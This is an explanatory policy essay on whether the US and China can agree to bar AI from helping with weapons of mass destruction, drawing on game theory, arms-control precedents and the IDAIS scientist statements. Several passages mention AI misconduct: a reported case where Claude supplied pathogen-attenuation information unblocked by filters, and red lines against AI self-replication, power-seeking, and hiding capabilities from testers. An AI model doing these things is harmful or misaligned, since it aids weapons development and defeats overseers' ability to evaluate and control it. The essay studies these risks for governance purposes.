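# Is help with weapons of mass destruction the AI red line that rival powers can most easily agree on?

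## What is the claim, and what would count as agreement?

An AI red line is a limit on what artificial intelligence systems may do, or on what people may use them for. Its supporters want it to hold regardless of the benefits of crossing it. Campaigners, scientists and governments have proposed many. One of the most common red lines covers weapons of mass destruction (WMD), meaning nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Many texts add radiological weapons and call the set CBRN. This red line would bar AI systems from helping a terrorist group make such a weapon, or helping a government get one that treaties forbid it to have. According to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026), the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international campaign, reports that its workshops converged on six areas: help with CBRN weapons, mass manipulation, children's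 safety, loss of control over AI, offensive hacking and lethal autonomous weapons.

The United States and China compete hard over AI, but many analysts and some officials think they can at least agree about weapons. This idea now has practical importance because the two governments discuss AI at the highest level. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026 and again in Washington in September, when both sides agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). In Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans must stay involved in major military decisions, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

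### The terms

Unlike an ordinary rule, a red line is not weighed case by case. A pharmacy might let its chatbot answer questions about side effects and opening hours but forbid it to issue prescriptions, even to a patient who clearly needs one on a Sunday night. The pharmacy keeps the ban even though it does some harm in such cases.

*Weapons assistance* is help from an AI system that brings someone materially closer to making, obtaining or using a weapon of mass destruction. Finding the fault in somebody's process for producing such a weapon counts, even if the word "weapon" never comes up. Explaining to a school pupil why states banned nerve gas does not, because it doesn't bring the pupil materially closer to making, obtaining or using it.

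*Uplift* is how much more a person can do with an AI system than with the other means available to them. Suppose that two in ten home bakers can make a croissant with a cookbook and a search engine, and five in ten can with an AI model as well. The uplift is three in ten. If five in ten could already do it with the cookbook alone, the model would have added nothing. Researchers can measure uplift for dangerous work in the same way. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) describes a study in which people of varying skill work in a controlled biosafety laboratory. The experimenters check whether AI guidance makes them faster or more accurate than the published literature alone would, and harmless procedures can stand in for the dangerous ones. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, who runs the American AI developer Anthropic, gives a rough figure from the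 company: by mid-2025 its models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success in several relevant areas.

A *non-state actor* is a person or group not acting under a state's authority. The debate concerns the few that are malicious, and *AI risks from non-state actors*, by Kyle Chan of Brookings, lists individuals, terrorist networks and criminal organisations among them. One such group, the cult Aum Shinrikyo, released sarin nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 and killed 14 people without the help of AI.

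A *proliferator* is a state or network that seeks weapons barred to it or helps others obtain them. A smuggling ring can be both a proliferator and a non-state actor. But proliferators are often governments, which have allies and trading partners in a way that a cult does not. Most people who say that rivals can agree on this red line are writing about non-state actors, and readers can easily assume that they mean proliferators too.

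### Who counts as a rival power

The rivals here are the United States and China. Chan points out that American and Chinese laboratories develop and run the vast majority of the world's top AI models, and that the two countries host the most powerful computing clusters. A rule would therefore reach most of the systems that matter if both countries kept it, but if either ignored it, anyone could exploit the gap. Europe "writes some of the world's most demanding AI rules", according to GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), an article that a Geneva security policy institute republished from Forbes. The European Union's AI Act places obligations on the developers of the most capable general-purpose models, most of whom are American or Chinese. Europe therefore matters here mainly as a rule-maker whose law foreign companies must follow if they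 want its customers. Russia is also a rival of the United States, and its consent would matter to a new weapons treaty. But it is not one of the two "AI superpowers", as Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, calls the United States and China in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026).

### Three strengths of the claim

People who say that the rivals can agree on this red line may mean any of the following:

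1. The powers share an interest. None of them wants AI to help terrorists or proliferators get weapons of mass destruction.
2. The powers agree on a rule. Each accepts that AI systems must not give weapons assistance.
3. This is the easiest AI rule for them to agree on.

The first claim is about what governments want. It can be true while the second is false, because governments can fear the same outcome without agreeing on who must do what to prevent it. The third claim compares this red line with others, so evidence about weapons assistance alone cannot establish it.

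On a close reading, most advocates make the first claim and hope for the second. An early example, The Diplomat's *The 2024 China-US AI Dialogue Should Start With an Eye on Chem-Bio* (March 2024), argued that "neither power wants to see chemical and biological weapons spread any further". In May 2026, a week before the Beijing summit, MacCarthy and Schonander's *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (2026) urged the Trump administration to "seek common ground" with China on keeping AI from helping "bad actors" get biological or chemical weapons, which implies that the two countries had not yet found it. MacCarthy and Schonander also said that the purpose should not be to negotiate specific outcomes.

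Knight and Singer, writing in *Foreign Affairs* a month earlier, thought the two countries could agree on "a subset of severe global dangers that unambiguously threaten both countries". They propose a shared understanding of the risks and shared methods for testing models and building safeguards, which is less than the safety pact their essay is sometimes taken to call for. The two sides would discuss how to run a safety test but withhold the results, so that neither gives away secrets. Knight and Singer appeal to each country's self-interest. Chan likewise writes of "a shared national interest", but goes further, proposing joint guidelines that would limit what models may output on cyber, chemical and biological topics. Without them, Chan fears "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker picks whichever country's model has the weakest restrictions.

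Few people assert the second claim flatly. The GCSP article comes closest. It says that "almost no government dissents" on AI that makes it easier for a terrorist to design a pathogen, but also concedes that "shared anxiety is not a policy", and a lack of dissent is far from a rule. The article's best evidence from the two rivals is a statement of intent from one side. After the Beijing summit, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", as quoted by MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

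At least one Chinese writer supports the third claim. Zheng Lefeng, one of the Chinese contributors to the Brookings essays, writes that this subject has "several relative advantages" over military and economic affairs. Zheng reasons that neither country has to restrain its own AI development, and that both only have to keep third parties away from the most dangerous capabilities. Zheng still describes red lines only as something the two sides might reach. Amodei, a self-described sceptic about most international cooperation on AI, allows that biological weapons "may be one narrow area where there is some chance of achieving global restraint". This is a modest claim, but Amodei makes it about no other area in that essay.

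The one attempt to measure which topic is easiest gives a mixed answer. Before the September summit, Jay Kimmel, in *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety*, asked 13 experts to score twelve possible topics for a US-China dialogue from 1 to 5, once for feasibility and once for value. Some of the topics came from Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*. Seven of the experts were former US officials who had taken part in government talks with China (Track 1). The other six worked on AI safety or in Track 2 talks, where scientists, scholars and former officials meet without government authority. On the two scores combined, CBRN threats, biosecurity controls on models, risks from non-state actors and nuclear risk were among the highest-rated topics. On feasibility alone, the former officials put only nuclear risk and the use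 of new models to repair flaws in open-source software above 50%, so they did not see weapons assistance as the easiest topic. This is weak evidence, because the 13 experts came from one former diplomat's circle and all the officials were American. Still, it fits an earlier view. In *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023), experts told Breaking Defense that the "low-hanging fruit" was to keep AI away from the control of nuclear weapons.

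### The sceptics

In July 2026 MacCarthy and Schonander, who had called for talks in May, warned against expecting those talks to produce red lines. They were criticizing a proposal by Paul Triolo, an industry analyst, that the two governments define red lines around cyber operations, biosecurity, military escalation, model theft and use by non-state actors. They wrote that this "exceeds what can be reasonably hoped for in the next phase". They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and exchange methods for assessing and reducing risk, without trading concessions. Weapons misuse is on their short list of subjects, but they do not expect the meetings to produce a rule against it. They say the parties should not aim for a treaty "or even shared norms", and that red lines might follow only after a gradual process had restored some trust.

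Their reasoning draws on Matt Sheehan's *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (2026). Sheehan thinks mutually binding agreements "with real teeth" are probably out of reach for now, and expects each country to reduce the risks for the sake of its own security, whatever the other does. If that is right, the rivals could end up with much the same rule without ever agreeing on it. This counts against the second claim as a forecast about diplomacy, but the rivals would still share an interest. Evidence of the rule would then be found in domestic law and company conduct, even if a summit communiqué might show nothing.

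James Lewis is harsher, calling demands for an international agreement premature and "an expression of emotion and concern" in CEPA's *Negotiating AI limits and biological weapons*. Lewis describes two forms an agreement could take. Leaders could promise not to use AI in research on advanced biological weapons, which Lewis thinks unlikely while the Chinese and Russian governments are preoccupied and the American government prefers to discuss trade. Or negotiators could set performance thresholds, as the Missile Technology Control Regime does for a missile's range and payload, but nobody yet understands AI well enough to write thresholds that would last. Lewis would rather amend existing instruments such as the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. The objection to thresholds seems stronger than the objection to a promise, because the promise covers states' own research, and a government might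 refuse to make it but still be glad for chatbots to turn terrorists away.

### Five tests of substance

Kimmel notes that both governments may have reasons to talk and do nothing: a joint statement fills out a thin summit, makes a leader look responsible, or delays something binding. Agreement of that kind is *declaratory*. It obliges nobody to change what they do. *Substantive* agreement is defined, binding in some form, costly to keep and open to some check. Five questions separate the two:

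1. Do the powers name the same line?
2. Is it defined well enough to judge a case?
3. Does it bind anyone at home?
4. Has keeping it cost anything, or changed anyone's conduct?
5. Can the other side check?

The claim that the powers share an interest can be true even if the answer to all five questions is no. The claim that they agree on a rule needs a yes to at least the first two, and is worth little without some success on the rest. Judging whether this red line is the easiest to agree on requires asking the same questions about other red lines as well.

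The claim is hard to pin down because its advocates describe different red lines. Bessent spoke of who gets hold of a model. In May, MacCarthy and Schonander wrote about what a model helps people to acquire, and named biological and chemical weapons but not nuclear ones. The Diplomat article focused less on chatbots than on biological design tools, specialised AI systems that help scientists to design proteins and other molecules. A rule for general-purpose models might miss those tools entirely. The same words can also mean different things. Xi's call in July 2026 for AI that is "secure and controllable" could refer to protecting users or, as Kimmel cautions, to protecting China's own technology from foreigners.

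A red line against help with biological weapons is hard to define because the same research can serve peaceful or hostile ends. Nathan Paxton, in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Trump-Xi Summit*, observes that one can infer almost nothing about a user's intent from their use of a biological tool. Paxton cites a case from Anthropic's threat report of September 2026, in which a user sought help with such dual-use research, with an explicit focus on attenuation, which means weakening a pathogen. Anthropic's model Claude supplied the information, and the filters did not block it. A rule of "no help with biological weapons" is not enough to settle whether that crossed the line. Neither is a threshold for computing power, such as the band of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ training operations that the GCSP article discusses, because it separates large models from small ones without specifying what either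 may tell a user.

A rule is binding within a country if someone there faces consequences for breaking it. Statutes and licence conditions count in full, while a company's own policy counts for less because the company can drop it. Amodei points out that some developers run classifiers, separate programs that detect and block weapons-related output, but that nothing obliges a company to keep them.

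The classifiers also cost money, which bears on the fourth question. In some of Anthropic's models they account for close to 5% of the total cost of answering users, and Amodei fears that rivals will save the money by going without them. Paying for classifiers is better evidence of agreement than signing a statement, but it is evidence only about the company that pays, which may have reasons that no foreign government shares. By contrast, in November 2024 Xi and Joe Biden, then US president, only issued a statement affirming human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, the two sides negotiated the timing and setting of the announcement. Neither side's adherence depended on the other's, because each already thought the restraint was a good idea.

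Checking compliance may be the hardest test to meet. Sullivan writes that inspectors can count missiles, but that counting algorithms is "quite another" thing, and finding out everything an algorithm can do is harder still. Michael O'Hanlon adds, in the Brookings essays, that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive physical footprint that made older arms control workable. Kimmel recalls a 2015 US-China agreement against stealing trade secrets by hacking. A theft broke the agreement only if it was intended to give companies a competitive advantage. Neither government trusted the other to judge intent, and the agreement did not last. Some proposed checks are less demanding. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposes that outside evaluators work inside each AI company with the access of an employee, and has committed Anthropic to this, although letting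 those evaluators report to a rival government would go further. Sheehan would accept less, because officials who talk regularly can often tell whether their counterparts have thought seriously about a danger and worked to guard against it. That check is weak and meets the test only partly, at best.

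## Why would rival powers want the same thing here?

Advocates of this red line argue that the American and Chinese governments each have reason to keep AI from helping terrorists make a weapon of mass destruction, even if each cares only about protecting its own people. They rarely appeal to goodwill between the two.

### The argument from interest

The US and China are both possible targets. In Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, an interview from just before the Beijing summit, Chan starts from this point and adds that cooperating on the problem does not require "broad trust" or compromising on national interests.

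A contagious pathogen also crosses borders. If terrorists released one in either country, air travellers could carry it to the other within days. *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026) quotes Fred Teng, who heads the America China Public Affairs Institute, as saying that AI dangers in general "do not respect borders" and calling cooperation against them "responsible self-protection". The article appeared in the state-run China Daily, so Beijing is at least content for foreigners to read this argument. The argument is much stronger for contagious diseases than for other weapons of mass destruction. A nerve gas attack in Chicago would do almost no direct harm in Chengdu, so the shared interest in preventing chemical attacks is mainly that either country could be the next target.

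Rivals usually worry about which of them comes out ahead, but neither does if a terrorist group gets a weapon. Zheng Lefeng makes this point in the Brookings essays, which describe the problem as one of technical governance rather than "relative power balances". The point is probably the weakest part of the argument, because it holds for a group that answers to nobody but may fail for a proliferator that one of the powers considers a friend.

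Finally, treaties already forbid the end use of such help. The United States and China both belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so neither would have to make a new concession to agree that terrorists may not have such weapons. But governments can agree that a weapon is illegal and still resist every means of checking compliance. O'Hanlon notes that negotiators have never managed to add a verification system to the Biological Weapons Convention, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes talks under the convention as slow-moving and the United States as historically reluctant.

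This shows at most that both governments want the same outcome. Whether they will adopt the safeguards needed to achieve it depends on how burdensome those safeguards are and whom they protect.

### A two-state example

Imagine two states, each with its own AI developers. A state that makes its developers install safeguards spares itself an expected harm *h*, and spares its rival the same amount. It bears the cost, *c*, alone. Expected harm is the damage from an attack multiplied by its probability. Suppose that one state's safeguards cut the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by one in a thousand, and that the attack would cost each country $10 trillion. Then *h* is $10 billion a year. (The figures are made up.)

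If both states install safeguards, each gains 2*h* − *c*, because it benefits twice and pays once. A state that acts alone gains *h* − *c*. A state that leaves the job to its rival gains *h* for nothing. In billions of dollars a year, compared with a world where neither acts, one state's position is:

| Cost of safeguards | Both act | It acts alone | Only its rival acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | +14 | +4 | +10 |
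| 15 | +5 | −5 | +10 |
| 25 | −5 | −15 | +10 |

When *c* is below *h*, as in the top row, each state should act whatever the other does, since acting always leaves it 4 better off. Sheehan expects this case, in which each country reduces the risk for its own sake. A joint statement would not change what either government does.

When *c* is between *h* and 2*h*, both states gain from a deal, but each is tempted to break it. At a cost of 15, a state gains 5 if both keep the deal, but 10 if it cheats while its rival complies. If it expects its rival to cheat, it also does better by cheating. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A deal would need a way to detect and punish cheating. When *c* is above 2*h*, the safeguards cost more than they are worth even if both states install them, so neither gains from a deal.

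The two governments might also disagree about *h*. Suppose Washington thinks each country's safeguards benefit the United States by 20, while Beijing doubts that chatbots add much to a textbook and puts the benefit to China at 4. If safeguards cost each country 6, the United States would adopt them even alone. China would then gain 4 by doing nothing and only 2 by joining in, so it would leave the safeguards to the United States. Evidence about how much uplift the models give might then do more to bring China in than better treaty language.

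### When terrorists can choose their model

So far each state's safeguards do some good by themselves. Chan's worry about "safety arbitrage" suggests that they might not. If a terrorist can use whichever model is unguarded, one state's safeguards merely send the terrorist to the other state's models, and protection comes only if both act. With the same figures, the table becomes:

| Cost of safeguards | Both act | It acts alone | Only its rival acts |
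|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | +14 | −6 | 0 |
| 15 | +5 | −15 | 0 |
| 25 | −5 | −25 | 0 |

Before, each state would have installed safeguards costing 6 on its own. Now that money is wasted unless its rival installs them too. But neither state is tempted to cheat anymore. At a cost of 15, a state whose rival has acted gains 5 by acting and nothing by holding back. This is an assurance game, in which each state wants to act if the other does, but both may do nothing because neither is sure the other will act.

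Whether a state should expect to gain from installing safeguards depends on how confident it is that its rival will act too. If that confidence is *p*, the state gains 2*h* − *c* if the rival acts and loses *c* otherwise, for an average gain of 2*hp* − *c*. This is positive only when *p* is greater than *c*/2*h*, so the state needs to be more than 30% confident at a cost of 6 and more than 75% confident at a cost of 15. A bare promise might be enough for cheap safeguards, but a state would want evidence for expensive ones.

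Usage figures suggest that switching between AI models is easy. On OpenRouter, a marketplace through which developers reach many models, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September, according to Yang (2026) in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*. American companies use them too. But models differ in ability, and a terrorist whom safeguards push from the best model to a weaker one gets less capable help. Safeguards adopted only by the leading country therefore keep some value while its models are clearly better. That value shrinks as the gap closes, and China is determined to close it, according to The Standard's *AI rivalry overshadows push for guardrails at Xi Trump talks*.

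There are also more than two developers to worry about. If protection depended on ten others, each with an independent 95% chance of keeping its safeguards, the chance that all ten would keep them would be about 60%. That is high enough to justify safeguards that cost 6, but not those that cost 15. Zheng likewise calls US-China cooperation necessary but "far from sufficient", because AI spreads much faster and more widely than earlier strategic technologies.

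Small, visible steps matter a lot in an assurance game. Qi Haotian, another Chinese contributor to the Brookings essays, recommends building trust "through practice rather than declaration", beginning with parallel safeguards on chemical and biological outputs and limited technical exchanges. Public chatbots suit this approach unusually well because an American official can check whether a Chinese chatbot refuses dangerous requests by opening an account and trying some, without sending inspectors. But the official would learn nothing this way about models that a company or an army keeps private.

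### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The United States and the Soviet Union once faced a similar problem with nuclear weapons. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), they and Britain agreed to help keep the bomb from states that did not have it. *Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023), a study for the American research organisation CNA, traces the treaty to a bargain the two superpowers struck between 1964 and 1966.

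The obstacle was West Germany. Washington was planning a fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries. Moscow saw the fleet as a step towards a German bomb, and the Soviet leaders who took power on 14 October 1964 soon called it incompatible with a non-proliferation treaty. Two days after they took power, China tested its first nuclear weapon, which made both superpowers more anxious about who might be next. In December President Lyndon Johnson told the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, that he wanted to stop others from following China, and Gromyko said Moscow wanted the same. Neither side showed any flexibility for nearly another year. By late 1966 the United States had given up the fleet, and the Soviet Union had accepted American nuclear weapons on allied territory as long as Americans kept custody of them. Alberque (2017) finds that the two governments cooperated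 closely in writing the treaty to let these NATO arrangements continue.

So the rivals had declared a common aim at the highest level about two years before they had a deal. They feared different countries. In February 1964 the Soviet ambassador stressed Germany, while the US secretary of state said that America's main concern was China. Rivals can evidently accept the same rule for different reasons, which is encouraging for an AI agreement. The two-year delay is less encouraging, because it suggests that a shared interest may not get rivals far until they have settled what each must give up.

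McDonnell attributes the success to three conditions. Neither side gained on the other, both were thinking years ahead, and neither could easily cheat in secret, because a multinational nuclear fleet would have been hard to hide. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 failed partly because the last condition was missing. New data made American officials doubt that they could detect secret Soviet tests. Inspections strict enough to reassure them were too intrusive for Moscow, and the Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961. Safeguards on AI models seem to give neither side an advantage over the other, but cheating would be hard to hide only in models that outsiders can test. It is unclear whether governments in an AI race can think years ahead.

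In the mid-1960s, American intelligence warned that as many as 15 countries had incentives to go nuclear. Only five more have built the bomb since the Nonproliferation Treaty was signed, and one of them, South Africa, gave it up, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), which introduces declassified records of the negotiations. The comparison is loose, because some countries with an incentive to build a bomb might never have built one anyway. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) credits the treaty and its enforcement with a substantial reduction in proliferation. It likens the superpowers to a cartel that coerced the holdouts and could do so only because most states complied voluntarily. Etel Solingen, whose work the National Security Archive also cites, accepts that the regime had some successes but thinks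 leaders' need to survive politically at home may have mattered more.

India, Israel and Pakistan stayed out of the treaty and built weapons, North Korea left it, and France and China joined only in the 1990s. The treaty has no enforcement provisions. Before it opened for signature, a State Department analyst warned that a country could legally get to the brink of a bomb, withdraw, and build one quickly. The cooperation behind the treaty has also weakened. *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, a brief from the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, describes Russia and China as now obstructing sanctions they once supported. It also blames American conduct, including the 2018 US withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal, for reducing the other powers' trust.

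Another reason the NPT is an imperfect precedent is that it restrains states. It kept terrorists from the bomb only indirectly, by making governments control the materials and technology within their borders. AI has no equivalent of a stock of enriched uranium that governments can guard. Zheng thinks the NPT experience "cannot be directly transplanted" to AI because people can get advanced models cheaply and often without any government knowing.

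### Resolution 1540

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1540* (2004) is a closer match because it deals directly with non-state actors. The Council adopted it unanimously under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows it to bind every member state. The resolution requires states not to support non-state actors who try to get nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. States must also pass and enforce laws against anyone who makes or acquires such weapons, or who assists or finances the attempt, and they must control related materials, including equipment and technology.

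The permanent members of the Security Council agreed on Resolution 1540 quickly, circulating drafts from October 2003 before the Council voted the following April. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, reports that China was the last of the five to agree, and only after the drafters removed the word "interdict", which would have encouraged states to stop suspect shipments. The text also avoids the issue of state responsibility by defining a non-state actor as someone not acting under any state's lawful authority. This made the resolution easier to accept but left a gap in its coverage. Datan thinks it unclear whether it would have covered the smuggling network of the Pakistani nuclear scientist A.Q. Khan, which was closely tied to the Pakistani state.

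Resolution 1540 has lasted well, and it survived 2022 more easily than most agreements among the great powers. In November of that year, nine months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Security Council voted unanimously to extend the mandate of the committee that oversees the resolution by ten years, according to *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a page from UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. By August 2025, 185 states had reported on their measures under the resolution and eight had not, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Reaffirms Importance of 1540 Committee*, a summary of a Council meeting.

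Implementation has been weaker, and weakest for biological weapons, where the worry about AI is greatest. The BWC ISU (2022), which supports the Biological Weapons Convention, reported that 61% of possible measures were on record worldwide for nuclear weapons, 58% for chemical weapons and 50% for biological weapons. Enforcement may well be lower, since these figures cover only measures on record.

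The powers have also fought over the committee itself. At the August 2025 meeting, the American delegate accused Russia of keeping the committee's experts away from events on sensitive subjects such as synthetic pathogens, and China of blocking the year's programme of work by spreading a false account of how export controls affect trade. China rejected the charge against it. In March 2026 the committee had no chair and only six of its nine experts, according to *Non-Proliferation* (2026) by the independent organisation Security Council Report. The United States wanted the experts to work with less oversight, while Russia wanted them under the committee's strict direction. Some 22 years after the resolution passed, the committee did publish its first technical guide to export controls, a voluntary one (UNODA, 2026).

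It is doubtful that the resolution covers AI. Its definition of related materials includes technology only if a relevant treaty or arrangement covers it or a state has put it on a national control list. A government could list an AI model, but the text does not require it to. At the August 2025 meeting, Algeria's delegate named AI as one reason the terrorist threat had grown. Russia's delegate objected to bringing "digital development and information security" into the committee's work. All five permanent members had accepted the duty to keep these weapons from terrorists, but they still could not agree on what the committee overseeing that duty should discuss.

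### The security dilemma

Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative points out that each government may worry about the other's biological weapons as much as it worries about terrorists. This complicates the argument from interest, in which the rival is a partner against terrorists. Paxton draws on the political scientist Robert Jervis, who argued that leaders act more on how they read ambiguous signals than on objective facts. According to Jervis, they generally assume the worst of a rival, and suspicion in one area spreads to others. The result can be a *security dilemma*, in which steps one country takes to defend itself look threatening to the other, which responds in kind.

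Paxton applies this to the AI race. Prominent Americans say that the United States must keep its lead and deny China the gains. Some prominent voices also say that the technology has a 10 to 25% chance of ending humanity. Together, these statements may make Beijing feel threatened, even if Washington tries to reassure it. Beijing might then think it more likely that the United States wants a biological weapon, even if nothing has changed in American laboratories. China cannot easily check, because the tools for making vaccines and biological weapons overlap heavily.

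In the assurance game, fear of this kind raises the confidence each state needs in the other before it acts. A state may believe that if it installs safeguards and its rival does not, the rival will also gain a military advantage, which adds a loss of *d*. The state should then act only if *p* is greater than (*c* + *d*)/(2*h* + *d*). If safeguards cost 6 and *d* is 20, the threshold rises from 30% to 65%. Two governments that would otherwise have trusted each other enough to act against terrorists might no longer act.

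The best reply is Zheng's observation that this red line asks neither country to restrain its own AI development. A state that stops public chatbots from helping terrorists keeps its own models, laboratories and defensive research. If the rival cheats, the state has wasted what it spent on safeguards, but it is no weaker militarily than before. So *d* should be close to zero, and the bar should fall back towards 30%. The Cold War supports this, since Washington and Moscow made their NPT bargain while each had nuclear weapons aimed at the other. Paxton's argument doesn't rule out cooperation either. Paxton saw the September summit as a chance to begin work on AI and biological weapons. Christine Wormuth, who runs the same organisation, said in *NTI CEO Christine Wormuth on Opportunities to Strengthen Security Through Cooperation*, before the May summit, that the two presidents "have common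 interests" in reducing nuclear and biological risks.

The reply succeeds by excluding the states' own weapons programmes from the deal, and those programmes are what worry Paxton. Checking compliance can also revive suspicion. If American officials asked how a Chinese laboratory tests its models for biological risk, Beijing might reasonably wonder whether they wanted to make the models safer or to learn what Chinese biologists can do. McDonnell advises negotiators to make checks intrusive enough to catch cheating in time but not so intrusive that they become intelligence gathering. That looks feasible for public chatbots but would be much harder for specialised biological design tools, because the details an inspector would need are often the ones that would help a weapons programme.

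## What have scientists and policy experts from the rival countries agreed?

In March 2024, a group of scientists and former officials from China and the West agreed in writing on a red line against AI assistance with weapons. Such groups can discuss subjects that would make a rival government suspicious, because nobody has to act on what they say. This one met through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which four computer scientists had started the previous October: Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. Participants at the first meeting, near Oxford, had already warned that AI might soon help terrorists develop weapons of mass destruction, according to *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, a release from Russell's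 research centre, CHAI.

### The Beijing red lines

The second meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024. The participants signed IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which contains five red lines. No AI system should:

1. copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
2. unduly increase its own power and influence;
3. help people to develop weapons of mass destruction;
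4. carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or similar harm;
5. consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

The ban on deception helps enforce the rest of the list, because a model that could explain how to make a weapon but withheld this during testing would pass a safety test it should fail.

On weapons, the signatories agreed that AI must not "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction" or breach the Biological Weapons Convention or the Chemical Weapons Convention. "Actors" includes governments. Read literally, the line would stop American and Chinese weapons laboratories from using AI to design better nuclear warheads, and it is hard to imagine either government accepting that. The quoted wording covers only design, but a terrorist who wants to copy a known nerve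 agent needs help making it. The reference to the two conventions probably fills this gap for biological and chemical weapons, since both treaties also ban production. An AI system cannot itself violate a treaty between states, so the signatories presumably meant that it must not help anyone do what the treaties forbid. They named no nuclear treaty, so the line does not clearly cover help with enriching uranium for a bomb of known design.

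"Substantially" makes this a limit on uplift, but the signatories gave no figure. If a model raised a group's chance of building a weapon from 2% to 3%, the statement doesn't make clear whether that increase, of one percentage point or 50%, would be substantial. The signatories knew they had left this open, and asked for tests that would make the red lines usable before any model came close to crossing them. They also wanted developers to carry the burden of proof and governments to register the largest models and training runs. Under their proposal, countries whose rules fell short in an international audit would lose access to global markets.

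Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13*, a newsletter from a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, reports 24 signatories. According to the affiliations on the organisers' website, *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, about half came from China and only a handful from the United States, among them Russell and Dawn Song of Berkeley and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT. Many of the other Western signatories worked in Canada or Britain, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of modern AI. The statement is therefore better evidence of agreement between Chinese and Western scientists than between China and the United States.

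The Chinese signatories were also closer to their government than the American ones. Fu Ying is a former vice minister of foreign affairs, and Xue Lan, a Tsinghua dean, advises the State Council, China's cabinet. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counts Fu, Xue and Yao among the "key policy entrepreneurs" in Chinese AI safety. None of the American signatories' listed affiliations suggests similar standing in Washington. Senior people from two Chinese developers signed, Zhang Peng, the head of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, the head of research at ByteDance, but nobody from a leading American developer did. Concordia AI points out that neither man had expressed major concern about such risks before, but also that the statement did not commit their companies to anything concrete.

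On the second day the scientists presented the red lines to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). This is the organisers' own account, and they did not specify which of the five lines the officials liked.

### What became of the weapons line

At the next meeting, in Venice in September 2024, the participants included the weapons line only by referring to the Beijing red lines. They had turned to enforcement, as *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024) describes. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), they wrote that developers must show their own governments that their systems will not cross red lines such as those set in Beijing. A developer whose model came near a line would have to submit a *safety case*,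 a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community that the system is safe. Independent auditors would check it, and governments would fund research into ways of verifying one another's claims. The Venice statement went further than the Beijing one on whether the other side can check, which is the hardest of the five tests of substance. The American side was also a little stronger, with signatures from Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who runs the Carnegie Endowment.

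The statement signed in Shanghai in July 2025 was instead about deception and loss of control. The signatories warned that some AI systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". They called for verifiable red lines around actions AI must never take. Neither the organisers' summary nor Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) mentions weapons in connection with this statement.

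Chinese experts were still worried about weapons, though. Days later, at the World AI Conference in the same city, Yu Xiaohui warned that people could misuse advanced AI for CBRN weapons. Yu heads the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank that helps set Chinese AI standards. At the same conference, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned of systems that improve themselves until humans can no longer control them. Senior Chinese officials were evidently hearing both concerns.

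The choice of subject may also reflect who was invited more than what governments think. IAPS's *International AI Safety Dialogues*, a guide for organisers of such meetings, concentrates on dialogues about "misaligned" AI, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, and on participants with a technical background. People chosen for their interest in that problem will probably write statements about it, whatever their governments think of bioterrorism. So the absence of weapons from the Shanghai statement is weak evidence that the earlier agreement had faded.

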